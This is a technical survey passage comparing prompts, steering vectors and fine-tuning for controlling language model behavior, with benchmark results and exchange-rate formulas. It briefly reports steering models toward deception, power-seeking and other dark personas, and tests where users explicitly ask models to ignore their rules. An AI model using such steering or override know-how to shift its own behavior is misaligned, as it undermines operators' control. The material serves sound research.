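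Held-out prompts are most informative when they differ in kind from the training prompts. Yang and colleagues built their interventions from English examples and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target concept often appeared about as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency fell further. Testing only on familiar prompts can therefore underestimate the damage. They also included a useful control, for which they shuffled the labels marking which examples showed the concept and then computed a vector by subtraction. Any effect of this vector comes from changing the activations, regardless of what the direction represents.

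Repeats matter especially for steering vectors, which are not very reliable. Bas and Novak summarize a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues found that many behaviors could not be steered at any layer or strength, and that some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. An average can hide such reversals. If steering raises a score by 20 points on 80% of prompts and lowers it by 20 on the rest, the average gain is still 12. Reporting the share of prompts on which the score moved the wrong way requires no extra runs.

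There is also no easy way to predict which vectors will work. Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked.

The last step is to publish the whole curve of effect against damage for each method, because the ranking can depend on which point is reported. In the Qwen results above, the prompt ranks last on the scores at coherence 80 but second in the other column.

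### A consistency check

Exchange rates allow one more test. Suppose N examples in a prompt have the same effect as steering strength m, and strength m has the same effect as t training steps. Then N examples should have the same effect as t steps when someone compares the two directly. If f converts examples to strength, g converts strength to steps, and h converts examples to steps, the check is

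h(N) = g( f(N) )

Because the curves bend, the experimenter has to match a number of examples to a steering strength, and that strength to a number of fine-tuning steps, all at one stated level of the behavior. Multiplying rates would work only if they were constant. For example, if one example always had the same effect as 0.1 units of strength, and one unit always had the same effect as 50 steps, one example would have the same effect as five steps.

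Converting prompt examples to steering strength, and then that strength to fine-tuning steps, should give the same number of steps as converting examples to steps directly. Testing this requires separate questions and seeds for each conversion. If all three conversions come from the same three curves, they agree by construction. For example, if 16 examples, a strength of 1.2 and 40 steps each bring the behavior to 80%, they automatically match one another. A harder test matches the methods on one measure and compares them on another, for example by matching on multiple-choice answers and then checking free text. If the two-stage conversion predicts 40 steps and the direct comparison gives 60, the experimenter has to check whether changing the seeds alone produces a difference that large. If it doesn't, the three comparisons probably differed in their starting points, their scorers or the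 behavior they changed. The two-stage conversion also fails for effects larger than steering can produce, though prompts may still convert directly to training steps there.

AxBench and the larger comparisons that followed it don't include this check. *Steer Like the LLM* covers the first conversion, since it trains steering to imitate prompts, but it doesn't cover weight changes. Someone may have tested the full chain elsewhere. Without such a test, a rate calculated by chaining two others is a guess, and measuring it directly is safer.

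### AxBench and its successors

AxBench is the usual starting point because it was the first benchmark to compare prompts, fine-tunes and many kinds of steering on hundreds of open-ended concepts. The concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activations into many separate features. The model answers an ordinary instruction while the method being tested pushes it toward the concept. A judge then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any criterion makes it zero.

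The table includes later results on the same concepts, all from the sets for layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.731 | 1.075 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| Full fine-tune (20 concepts only) | 0.714 | not run | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| Vector made by subtraction | 0.178 | 0.322 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
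| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | Wu, Arora and colleagues |
| LoRA with preference training | 0.793 | 0.631 | Wu, Yu and colleagues |
| Vector with preference training | 0.606 | 0.892 | Wu, Yu and colleagues |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 | *Steer Like the LLM* |

In the original results, prompting scored highest, fine-tuning came second, and most steering methods scored far lower. Full fine-tuning's rank is uncertain because the team had the resources to test it on only 20 concepts, using the smaller model. Prompting scored almost 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while LoRA scored slightly lower, so the gap between them depends heavily on the model.

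Wu, Yu and colleagues changed the training with a method called RePS, which makes an answer containing the concept more likely than an ordinary answer to the same instruction, and does the opposite when the intervention is reversed. Given the same number of tuning runs, LoRA beat the single vector on the 2B model and lost to it on the 9B model. The vector also beat LoRA on two larger models, scoring 1.230 against 0.950 at 12 billion parameters and 1.269 against 0.982 at 27 billion. Prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547 on those models, so it stayed ahead at larger sizes. The team notes that a longer tuning search might have helped LoRA.

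A-PSR is the only method in the table that beats prompting on both models. This result and Yang and colleagues' finding that steering beats a good prompt only by doing more damage can both be true, because AxBench's combined score lets a method make up for lower relevance by expressing more of the concept. A fluent answer scores 1.5 whether it gets 1 for the concept and 2 for relevance or the reverse. On the 2B model, A-PSR's higher score did come with a noticeable drop in relevance. AxBench also leaves out mathematics, bias, refusals and the other side effects that Yang and colleagues measured. They found that A-PSR raised expression of the concept by 1.30 points out of 2 on the 9B model, but lowered performance on their side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalized scale.

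Sparse autoencoders have also partly recovered. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had relied on poor labels for what each feature represents. They relabeled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting. Their procedure discards features that look hard to steer with and keeps the fifty best matches, so the result applies to well-chosen features, and a user with a particular concept in mind may not find a suitable feature for it.

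### From a broad aim to an exact phrase

Xu, Xu and colleagues tested how the ranking depends on the target's level of detail. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 targets covering personality, sentiment and language features, with eight in each area at each of three levels. At the broadest level, the target might be to express autonomy. The middle level specifies how to express it, such as through self-directed choice. The finest level requires particular wording, such as the term "self-authored". A judge rated each answer from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the score is again the harmonic mean.

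On Gemma-2-9B, three activation methods scored between 1.67 and 2.94 at the broadest level and between 0.05 and 1.72 at the finest. (Averaging the results for the three domains directly gives slightly higher ranges, 1.78 to 3.02 and 0.07 to 1.92, but an equally steep drop.) Prompting stayed near 3.0 throughout. Vectors made by subtraction dropped the most, from 2.76 to 0.07, which is about the unsteered model's baseline. A vector trained with RePS still scored 1.72 at the finest level, though it fell to about 1.0 on the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

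A likely reason is that a prompt can contain the required words, so the model only has to copy them. A vector made by subtraction averages over many answers in which the required term takes up only a few tokens, so it mostly captures tone and subject. It also pushes equally hard at every token, although the term needs to appear only once. Raising the strength does not fix this. The concept score often stayed low even after the rest of the answer had deteriorated.

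Adding more examples to the prompt didn't always help. For the two broader levels, the first few examples gave most of the gain. At the finest level, adding examples up to sixteen usually helped less and sometimes hurt, perhaps because the model picked up accidental features of the examples. The team did not test fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a LoRA's performance would hold up as the prompt's did or drop as the vector's did.

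These results help explain AxBench's rankings. Many of its concepts are narrow, which favors prompts, and steering would have ranked much closer to the top on a benchmark of broad traits.

### Dispositions and knowledge

The kind of behavior matters as well as its level of detail. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting in Llama-3.1-8B, using vectors made by subtraction at one layer and prompts that simply told the model who it was. Steering matched prompting on personality traits and did slightly better on misaligned behaviors such as deception and power-seeking (71.3 against 69.4 out of 100). It did much worse on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and even worse on public figures. They conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but cannot supply the knowledge a role requires. The model does have that knowledge, since a prompt naming Marie Curie is enough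 to bring out her biography. Adding a vector at one layer apparently doesn't trigger the same recall.

Steering's losses in this comparison are more trustworthy than its wins. The steered answers were much less coherent than the prompted ones, and the trait scores included no penalty for incoherence. Steering lost on public figures despite this advantage, so a fairer test would probably widen the gap. Its two-point lead on misaligned behaviors is much less reliable. *Steer Like the LLM* tested the same kind of vector in the same model on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. When the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, the vector scored 30.2 and the prompt 95.7. The two studies used different layers and prompts, but those differences don't obviously explain a 65-point gap.

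Better steering methods can still beat prompting on traits under equal conditions. When matched to prompting on coherence, A-PSR scored slightly higher than prompting in both Llama models (96.4 against 95.7 in the larger one) and clearly higher in Qwen. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it, so their study doesn't show where a small fine-tune falls on this divide between dispositions and knowledge.

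### The strength of the baseline

A method's lead also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Xenos and colleagues compared their steering method with a short instruction such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." In these results for Gemma-2-9B, the AxBench scores are out of 2 and the others are out of 100.

| Behavior | Unsteered | Short prompt | Vector made by subtraction | Their method |
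|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthfulness | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Prompting wins on AxBench's concepts, and steering wins on the other three behaviors. But the prompt made the model less truthful than no prompt, which suggests a poor prompt more than a limit on prompting. The steering method gained 12.7 points in truthfulness over the unsteered model and 20.3 over the prompted one. It was also tuned separately for each concept, while the prompt stayed a single line. The personality and emotion results would be more convincing if steering were compared with the best of several dozen prompts.

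The strength of a prompting baseline also depends on how well the model follows instructions. Braun and colleagues compared prompting and steering on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, and the two were about even in large ones. Both improved with model size, but prompting improved more.

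In a Llama model with one billion parameters, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt, where 0 is neutral and 1 is fully positive. Asking for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. In the eight-billion-parameter model, however, summaries steered for sentiment began to lose quality above a strength of about 1.5, and strong steering toward positive sentiment sometimes made models invent good news. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. The prompts were again short additions to a standard instruction, so these results may understate what prompting can do, even in small models.

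Weak baselines can also make steering look worse than it is. Many papers test steering only with a vector made by subtraction, so a paper that finds fine-tuning better than "steering" may have shown only that training works better than subtraction.

### Where steering wins

Steering has its clearest advantage when a user tries to override the instructions, because the user's text can contradict a system prompt but can't remove a vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 20 rules that told the model to avoid certain behaviors, using requests that explicitly asked it to ignore them. In Gemma-3-27B, a vector scored 0.734 out of 2 for keeping to the rule while still answering well, and a system prompt scored 0.275. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.870 and 0.427. Prompts became less effective as models grew, probably because larger models are better at following instructions,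 including the user's instruction to ignore the rule.

When users asked for an unwanted concept without attacking the system prompt, prompts suppressed it better than vectors in every model. The vectors' performance also depended heavily on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the vector scored 0.952 under attack at layer 20 but only 0.518 at layer 31, below the prompt's 0.561.

Steering also has an advantage in long conversations, since a system prompt gets further from the newest text while a vector acts on every new token. Xenos and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts and counted the replies that were both fluent and on concept. The share fell from 93% to 80% with their steering method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With a plain vector made by subtraction, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself, so the advantage depends on using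 a well-made vector. Five concepts are too few to show how general the advantage is.

In many practical settings, prompting and steering can be used together. Braun and colleagues found that shifting a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's sentiment by about half a point took a steering strength of about 1.5 alone, but only about 0.5 with a matching prompt. The lower strength matters because the damage from steering grows quickly with strength. *Steer Like the LLM* reports a similar benefit for instructions about format, such as answering in a set number of sections. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them with a prompt, 66.1% with a learned steering vector and 93.1% with both, while coherence barely changed.

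Combining steering and prompting can also produce behavior that neither method produces alone at moderate strength. Braun and colleagues got strongly toxic summaries from a three-billion-parameter Llama model at moderate strengths only when they used both together. A test of how far a model's behavior can move should therefore include the combination as a separate method, with its own tuning budget and curve.

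## Using examples as the unit of exchange

Examples are a convenient common unit for comparing prompts and fine-tunes, because the same sixteen question-and-answer pairs can go into a prompt or a training run. Researchers can also express the strength of a steering vector in examples, by measuring how many examples in the prompt it replaces.

### What a prompt was worth in 2021

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) made an early conversion of this kind. They used RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. The usual way to make such a model classify text was to attach a classifier head, a new layer that turns the model's activations into one score per class, and fine-tune the whole model. The alternative was to write the input as, for example, a passage followed by a question and a blank, and fine-tune the model to fill the blank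 with "Yes" or "No". Both methods involve fine-tuning, so the prompt is part of the training setup rather than a replacement for training.

For each task they trained both versions on 10 examples, then 15, 20, and so on up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size. They plotted accuracy against the number of examples and found the range of accuracies that both curves covered. At any accuracy in that range, the horizontal distance between the curves is the number of examples the prompt saves. They averaged this distance by dividing the area between the curves by the height of the range. Suppose the range runs from 70% to 80%. The prompted model needs 100 examples to reach 70% and 500 to reach 80%, while the model with a head needs 300 and 1,500. The prompt saves 200 examples at 70% and 1,000 at 80%, and if the saving grows evenly in between, the average is 600.

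The control experiment replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model had to learn, for example, which name stood for "Yes". The last column shows how many fewer examples the model needed with the meaningful words than with the names.

| Task | Saved by the prompt | Saved by meaningful answer words |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 |
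| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 |
| RTE (a smaller task like MNLI) | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 |
| CB (a task like MNLI with 250 examples) | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 |

These numbers are large partly because a new head starts with no connection between its outputs and the classes, so the first examples go toward teaching it which output is which. A prompted model already links "Yes" to agreement. This link seems to explain most of the advantage on CB, where replacing such words with names removed 78 of the 90 examples. On MNLI the names made almost no difference, so the advantage there must come mainly from the format, which lets the model keep doing what it did in its original training.

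The numbers also depend on how one measures accuracy. When Le Scao and Rush gave more weight to gains near the top of the curve, the prompt's advantage grew on CB and MNLI and shrank on BoolQ. Current language models answer in text without a new head, so someone choosing between a prompt and a fine-tune today should not expect to save 3,500 examples. Le Scao and Rush's method of comparing two curves to express a prompt's advantage as a number of examples is still useful.

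### Examples in the prompt against examples in training

In a recent comparison, Skianis and Likas varied the number of examples given to Qwen2.5-0.5B on six word tasks, using the same examples in the prompt and in training. The table shows average accuracies in percent, and "Adam" means full fine-tuning with the standard Adam training algorithm.

| Number of examples | In the prompt | Adam | LoRA | Rank-1 update to one matrix |
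|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | | | |
| 2 | 63.4 | | | |
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 88.6 |

Matching accuracies gives the exchange rate. LoRA, for example, scores 70.4% after training on four examples. Prompting passes 70.4% somewhere between two and four examples, and if accuracy rises evenly with each doubling, it does so at about 2.8. The same calculation for the other cells gives the number of in-context examples that match each training run:

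| Examples used in training | Adam | LoRA | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| 32 | no match | no match | 14.3 |

For up to sixteen examples, one example in the prompt is equivalent to 1.6 to 1.7 examples in full fine-tuning, 1.3 to 1.4 in LoRA training, and about one in the rank-1 update. This conversion fails at 32 examples because Adam and LoRA score higher than any prompt tested, while the rank-1 update has stopped improving. The 14.3 in the last row is also approximate, since a change of half a percentage point in accuracy shifts it by more than one example.

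These rates make fine-tuning look more efficient with examples than it is, because each training run also used 30 development items to choose its learning rate and other settings. A LoRA run "on four examples" therefore used 34 labelled examples, while the prompts needed no such tuning.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks, and a rate of 1.3 does not fit either of the following two. For translating English words into French, LoRA training on sixteen examples gave 75%, only slightly more than the 72% from a single example in the prompt. For doubling a number, the same amount of training gave 99%, compared with 81% from 32 examples in the prompt.

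### Where the rate reverses or disappears

The ranking of prompting and fine-tuning can reverse with harder tasks and more data. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, using three sizes of Gemma 2. They avoided needing separate development items by testing the model on each new example before training on it. For prompting, they reported the best result from prompts with 1 to 100 examples.

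| Model size | 30 available: in prompt | 30 available: trained | About 150 available: in prompt | About 150 available: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.2% | 27.3% | 37.6% | 50.7% |
| 9 billion | 57.1% | 52.8% | 56.6% | 69.7% |
| 27 billion | 64.6% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 72.6% |

Prompting was ahead at every model size with 30 examples, but fine-tuning was well ahead with about 150, because extra examples had stopped improving the prompts. No number of in-context examples tested on the 9-billion-parameter model matched training on 150. The point where fine-tuning overtakes prompting also depends on the kind of fine-tune. With 30 examples, LoRA reached 59.1% on the 9-billion-parameter model, slightly above the prompt, though the margin is about as large as the uncertainty.

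Their most extreme case is a parity task, in which the model reads a string of 20 binary digits and outputs Even or Odd for each digit. The 27-billion-parameter model got every string right after training on about 100 examples. With 300 examples in the prompt instead, it got fewer than 2% right, so no exchange rate between prompt and training examples can be given above that accuracy. The prompts contained only examples, and a written explanation of the rule might have helped. On translation from rare languages into English, fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting, perhaps because training disturbed a skill the model already had.

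Bornschein and colleagues also fine-tuned on prompts that themselves contained examples, and kept examples in the prompt at test time. With this combination, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 68.7% using 30 examples and 78.7% using about 150, higher than with either method alone. They estimate that the combination needs a third to a tenth as much data for the same score. It is therefore worth trying when using examples to find out how much a model can do, since testing only the two separate methods would have understated this model's score by about nine points with about 150 examples.

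### Whether equal scores mean equal behavior

Two models can both score 88% while getting different questions right. Skianis and Likas checked for this by comparing the outputs of models with changed weights to those of the original model with sixteen examples in its prompt. They tested ordinary fine-tunes and weight edits written by frontier models. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each received the small model's weights and the sixteen examples, and had to edit the weights without gradient-based training.

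The finished edits averaged 88% to 93% accuracy, and on 83% to 87% of test items they gave the same output as the prompted model. The unedited model, with no examples, matched the prompted one on at most 6%. Fable 5.1's edits moved the model's activations in much the same direction as the examples did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.04 for random edits of the same size. The average for GPT-6 Astra's edits was 0.51.

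But ordinary fine-tunes were about as close, agreeing with the prompted model on 81% to 83% of items. When the prompted model was wrong, the edited models made the same mistake 12% to 20% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 13% to 18%. Two accurate models will agree on most items however they were produced, so the agreement figure is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks.

The number of examples is also less clear than it seems in these edits. In about half of the standard runs, the editing model wrote extra pairs, typically around 72. When a stricter version of the task forbade this, Gemini 4 Argon's average fell to 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra's to 81.0%, against 86.5% to 88.2% for the fine-tunes. The editing model has also already learned the world's capitals, so the sixteen examples it is given aren't comparable to sixteen examples in the tables above.

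The weight changes also matched prompting only on the wording used in training. When the test questions began with "Q:" instead of "Input:", accuracy fell to 13% for Fable 5.1's edits, 48% for the rank-1 fine-tune and 60% for LoRA. Prompting with the sixteen examples stayed at 89%, since those examples used the new wording too. On five other wordings, the fine-tunes averaged 17% to 30% and prompting averaged 80%. So the number of training examples needed to match one prompt example depends on the test wording as well as the task, and training examples help much less when users phrase the request differently.

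### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues brought steering onto the same scale, using the persona questions described earlier. They treat the probability of the persona's answer as a belief that the persona, and not its opposite, is the right one to follow. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds after the examples = log-odds before + log( p(examples | persona) / p(examples | opposite) )

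Write b for the log-odds before any examples. For a persona that the model rarely adopts, b is negative.

Each of the N examples in the prompt gives the persona's answer, so each fits the persona and not its opposite. If each mismatch counts equally against the opposite, the examples' evidence for the persona grows in proportion to N.

Real models gain less from each further example. Earlier work on prompts with many examples found that a model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as L(n) = L∞ + A/n^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains after any number of examples and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up A/n^α over N examples gives about A·N^(1−α)/(1 − α). Bigelow and colleagues use this total, divided by N, as a discount on the evidence. With γ standing for A/(1 − α), the discounted evidence is

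N · γN^(−α) = γN^(1−α)

This step is more of a motivation than a proof, because the loss that remains at each example isn't the same as the evidence gained from it. The case for the exponent depends on how well the curve fits.

For steering, they assume that the model represents the persona as a direction d in its activations, and that the log-odds rise linearly with distance along d. Adding m·d then raises the log-odds by a·m. In theory a is the squared length of d, but a real steering vector only approximates d, so they fit a to the data. Because the increase is the same for every input, they interpret steering as a change to the starting belief and examples as evidence.

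Adding the three parts gives

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The exponent 1 − α is the constant called c earlier. An intermediate equation in their paper has the signs reversed, which would make examples lower the probability. The formula here is the final version, which they fitted.

### The crossover

The persona's answer becomes more likely than its opposite when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the number of examples at which this happens for a given steering strength:

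N*(m) = ( −(a·m + b)/γ )^(1/(1−α))

This applies while a·m + b is negative. Once it reaches zero, steering alone brings the probability to 50%, so no examples are needed.

As an invented example, let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering or examples, the persona's answer has a probability of about 0.25%. The crossover is at (6/1.5)² = 16 examples without steering and (4/1.5)², or about 7.1, with m = 1. The table also gives the number of examples needed for a probability of 90%, where the log-odds are 2.2.

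| Steering strength | Examples for 50% | Examples for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 29.9 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.1 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 reduces the number of examples needed to reach the 50% level by 8.9, and raising it from 1 to 2 reduces it by another 5.3. At the 90% level, the reductions are 12.8 and 9.2. Both steps add exactly 2 to the log-odds, but the second saves fewer examples because each example adds more when the prompt contains fewer of them. The first 1.8 examples in an empty prompt add 2 to the log-odds, as do the last 8.9 of sixteen.

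For small changes in strength, holding the log-odds fixed gives the rate directly. One more unit of strength replaces

a·N^α / ( γ(1 − α) )

examples, where N is the number already in the prompt. In the invented case that is 10.7 examples per unit at N = 16 and 5.3 at N = 4.

### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona's dataset has 1,000 statements. They tested 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, at 29 steering strengths. For each setting, they sampled 100 random sets of examples and averaged the probabilities of the persona's answer. This gave 725 averages for each persona and model, to which they fitted the formula's four constants. They then repeatedly left out a few neighboring strengths, fitted the constants to the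 remaining data, and predicted the results at the omitted strengths.

| Model | Correlation for behavior | Correlation for crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |

The 70-billion-parameter model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, so its exchange rates would differ a lot from those of the smaller models, even though the same formula fits. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, in which the examples used deliberately swapped sentiment labels.

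These are good results for a formula with four constants, but they mostly test how well it fills in gaps. Over much of the range the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so leaving out three neighboring strengths still left plenty of data close by on each side. The correlation also doesn't show how many examples the predicted crossover was off by. The constants have to be fitted again for every persona. Narcissism responded less than the other four to both small steering strengths and examples, so a rate measured on psychopathy would have been wrong for it.

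The formula works only within the ranges of strengths given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, which are −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two personas. Outside these ranges, the formula still predicts that the answers approach certainty, but they actually drift toward chance. An exchange rate computed for a strength of 5 would therefore not describe the model's behavior.

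There are other limits:

- Nearly all of the tests involve a choice between a persona and its opposite. An open-ended answer can depart from a persona in many directions at once.
- The curves describe averages over 100 sets of examples. If the average crosses 50% at sixteen examples, some sets may have crossed at four and others at sixty, so the formula can't tell a user what one particular prompt will do.
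- Three of the four models have between seven and nine billion parameters, and the team ran all of them at reduced numerical precision (4-bit weights).
- Every vector came from subtraction, and trained vectors often behave quite differently.
- On some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Then a is about zero and no strength replaces even one example. Bigelow and colleagues don't know whether the fault lies with those models or with their way of making vectors.

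### Other curves that fit as well

A good fit doesn't show that this is the right formula. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas for how performance depends on the number of in-context examples, using small models trained on artificial data. Over the whole curve, all four had errors of 2.7% to 2.8% of the average probability. When the team fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the errors were 4.9% for the paper's Bayesian formula, 6.2% for a power law, 8.1% for a logistic curve and 11.4% for a power law with an upper bound.

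The difference matters for exchange rates because the Bayesian formula has no α. Its log-odds between two tasks grow in proportion to the number of examples, and the curve flattens because there is a maximum probability that each task gives its own examples. With α at zero, one unit of steering strength would always replace a/γ examples, whatever the prompt already contained. The high correlation for crossovers doesn't rule this out. In the invented case above, the crossovers at strengths 0, 1 and 2 lie on a curve, but their correlation with a straight line is still 0.99. The rate probably does vary with the number of examples, since the fits favored diminishing returns, but extrapolating it to prompts much longer than those tested is risky.

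Work by Arora and colleagues also hints at how fine-tuning might enter the formula. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior, but the model picked up that behavior from examples as readily as before. The fine-tune had changed b but not γ. If that holds in general, then in the invented case a fine-tune that raises b by 2 is equivalent to a steering strength of 1, and one that lowers b from −6 to −8 moves the crossover from 16 examples to 28. This puts all three interventions on one scale, but only if a small fine-tune changes nothing except b. The parity result is evidence against that for new skills, since training there produced an ability that examples in the prompt could not.

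In other tasks the formula needs more constants. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by a random walk over a hidden map, either a 4-by-4 grid or a ring. The model had to continue with a word next to the current one. Accuracy didn't start at zero or end at 100%, so they added a floor and a ceiling:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) · σ(b + γN^(1−α))

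Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, and N counts tokens of context instead of worked examples. The crossover is now halfway between floor and ceiling, which need not be 50%. They also proposed that b is lower for more complicated maps, and found that the model did need more text for the grid than for the ring. With only two maps, though, a straight line in complexity would fit any difference between them.

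Kowalyshyn and colleagues then looked inside the model and concluded that it does more than update a belief. It also seems to copy word pairs it has just seen. A steering vector pointing from ring to grid recovered 45% of the difference in the model's preference between the two, and did much less for word pairs that hadn't appeared in the text. If they are right, a steering vector can replace the part of the examples' effect that works through a general belief, but not the part that comes from copying specific details.

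### When new evidence arrives

All of the rates so far come from matching interventions by the answer they produce at one moment. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Answer, Different Future* that this leaves out how firmly the model holds the answer. They cite the work of Bigelow and colleagues as an example of comparing methods only by their predictions.

For example, someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should estimate the probability of heads on the next toss as (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 50%, but ten more heads in a row would raise the first estimate to 86% and the second to only 60%.

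Li and colleagues measured this. They gave a model some evidence about a coin, added new tosses, and estimated how strongly the old and new evidence each influenced its answer. If the old evidence has four times the influence of 16 new tosses, the old belief is worth 4 × 16 = 64 tosses, which is correct if it came from 64 tosses.

In nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters, a list of 64 tosses was worth between 20 and 53 tosses. A one-line summary giving only the numbers of heads and tails was worth between 9 and 151. Larger models came no closer to 64. When the model first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, both forms were worth between 58 and 67. So even prompts that contain the same information and produce the same current answer can lead to different answers later.

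Steering did worse on this test. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a steering vector could produce the same answer as a list of tosses, but sixteen new tosses then erased its effect. A neutral passage of the same length did not erase it, so the new evidence was responsible rather than the added distance. In Qwen3.8-27B, which replaces most of its attention layers with a different mechanism, the vector's effect survived the new tosses. Li and colleagues suggest that most of these models recalculate how much evidence supports an answer from the text each time instead of storing it, and a steering vector adds nothing to that text.

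For a single question this makes no difference, and the crossover formula is a reasonable guide within its tested range. In a long conversation it could matter a lot, because a vector and a set of examples that match at the start may differ after a few contrary messages. Researchers can check for this by matching them, adding the same new evidence to both, and measuring the behavior again.

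## Expressing prompts and steering vectors as weight changes

All the exchange rates so far come from matching behavior. If two interventions were mathematically the same change, a researcher could calculate the exchange rate instead of measuring it. This works exactly for a steering vector and one kind of weight change, but the mathematics is much less useful for prompts and fine-tunes than it first seems.

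### One formula for vectors and LoRA

Much of a model's work consists of steps that multiply an activation h by a weight matrix W and add a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias. Xu and colleagues, whose preference and utility curves appeared earlier, write steering vectors, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning of such a step in one form:

h' = (W + m₁·ΔW)h + (b + m₂·Δb)

A steering vector changes only the bias b, and LoRA changes only the weight matrix W, with ΔW = BA. Fine-tuning the whole step can change both. The output differs from the untouched model's by m₁·ΔW·h + m₂·Δb, where only the first term contains the input h.

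For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the untouched step returns its input unchanged. The steering vector is (0, 1), so it adds 1 to the second number. The LoRA update has B = (0, 1) as a column and A = (1, 0) as a row, so it adds the input's first number to its second.

| Input | With the steering vector | With the LoRA update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
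| (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |

A rank-1 LoRA update is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. In this example, both the steering vector and the LoRA update move the activation along the direction (0, 1). The vector always adds 1 to the second number, while the LoRA update adds 1, 0, −1 or 3, depending on the input. The two have the same effect on the input (1, 0), so testing only that input would not reveal the difference.

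The fixed vector that comes closest to this LoRA update adds the average, 0.75, which is wrong for all four inputs. It would do well if the first number were always near 1. The same split applies to a real model. If h̄ is the average activation over some set of prompts, then

ΔW·h = ΔW·h̄ + ΔW·(h − h̄)

A fixed vector can supply only the first part. Anyone with a LoRA update can compute both parts at each layer to measure how much a fixed vector would miss.

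Conversion in the other direction, from a steering vector to a weight change, is exact. Adding a vector v to the output of a step is the same as adding v to that step's bias, so an engineer can save a steering vector in the model's file, where it will act like a very small fine-tune. The two methods therefore differ in persistence because of where people store the change. The one difference in effect is that a bias acts at every token, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt.

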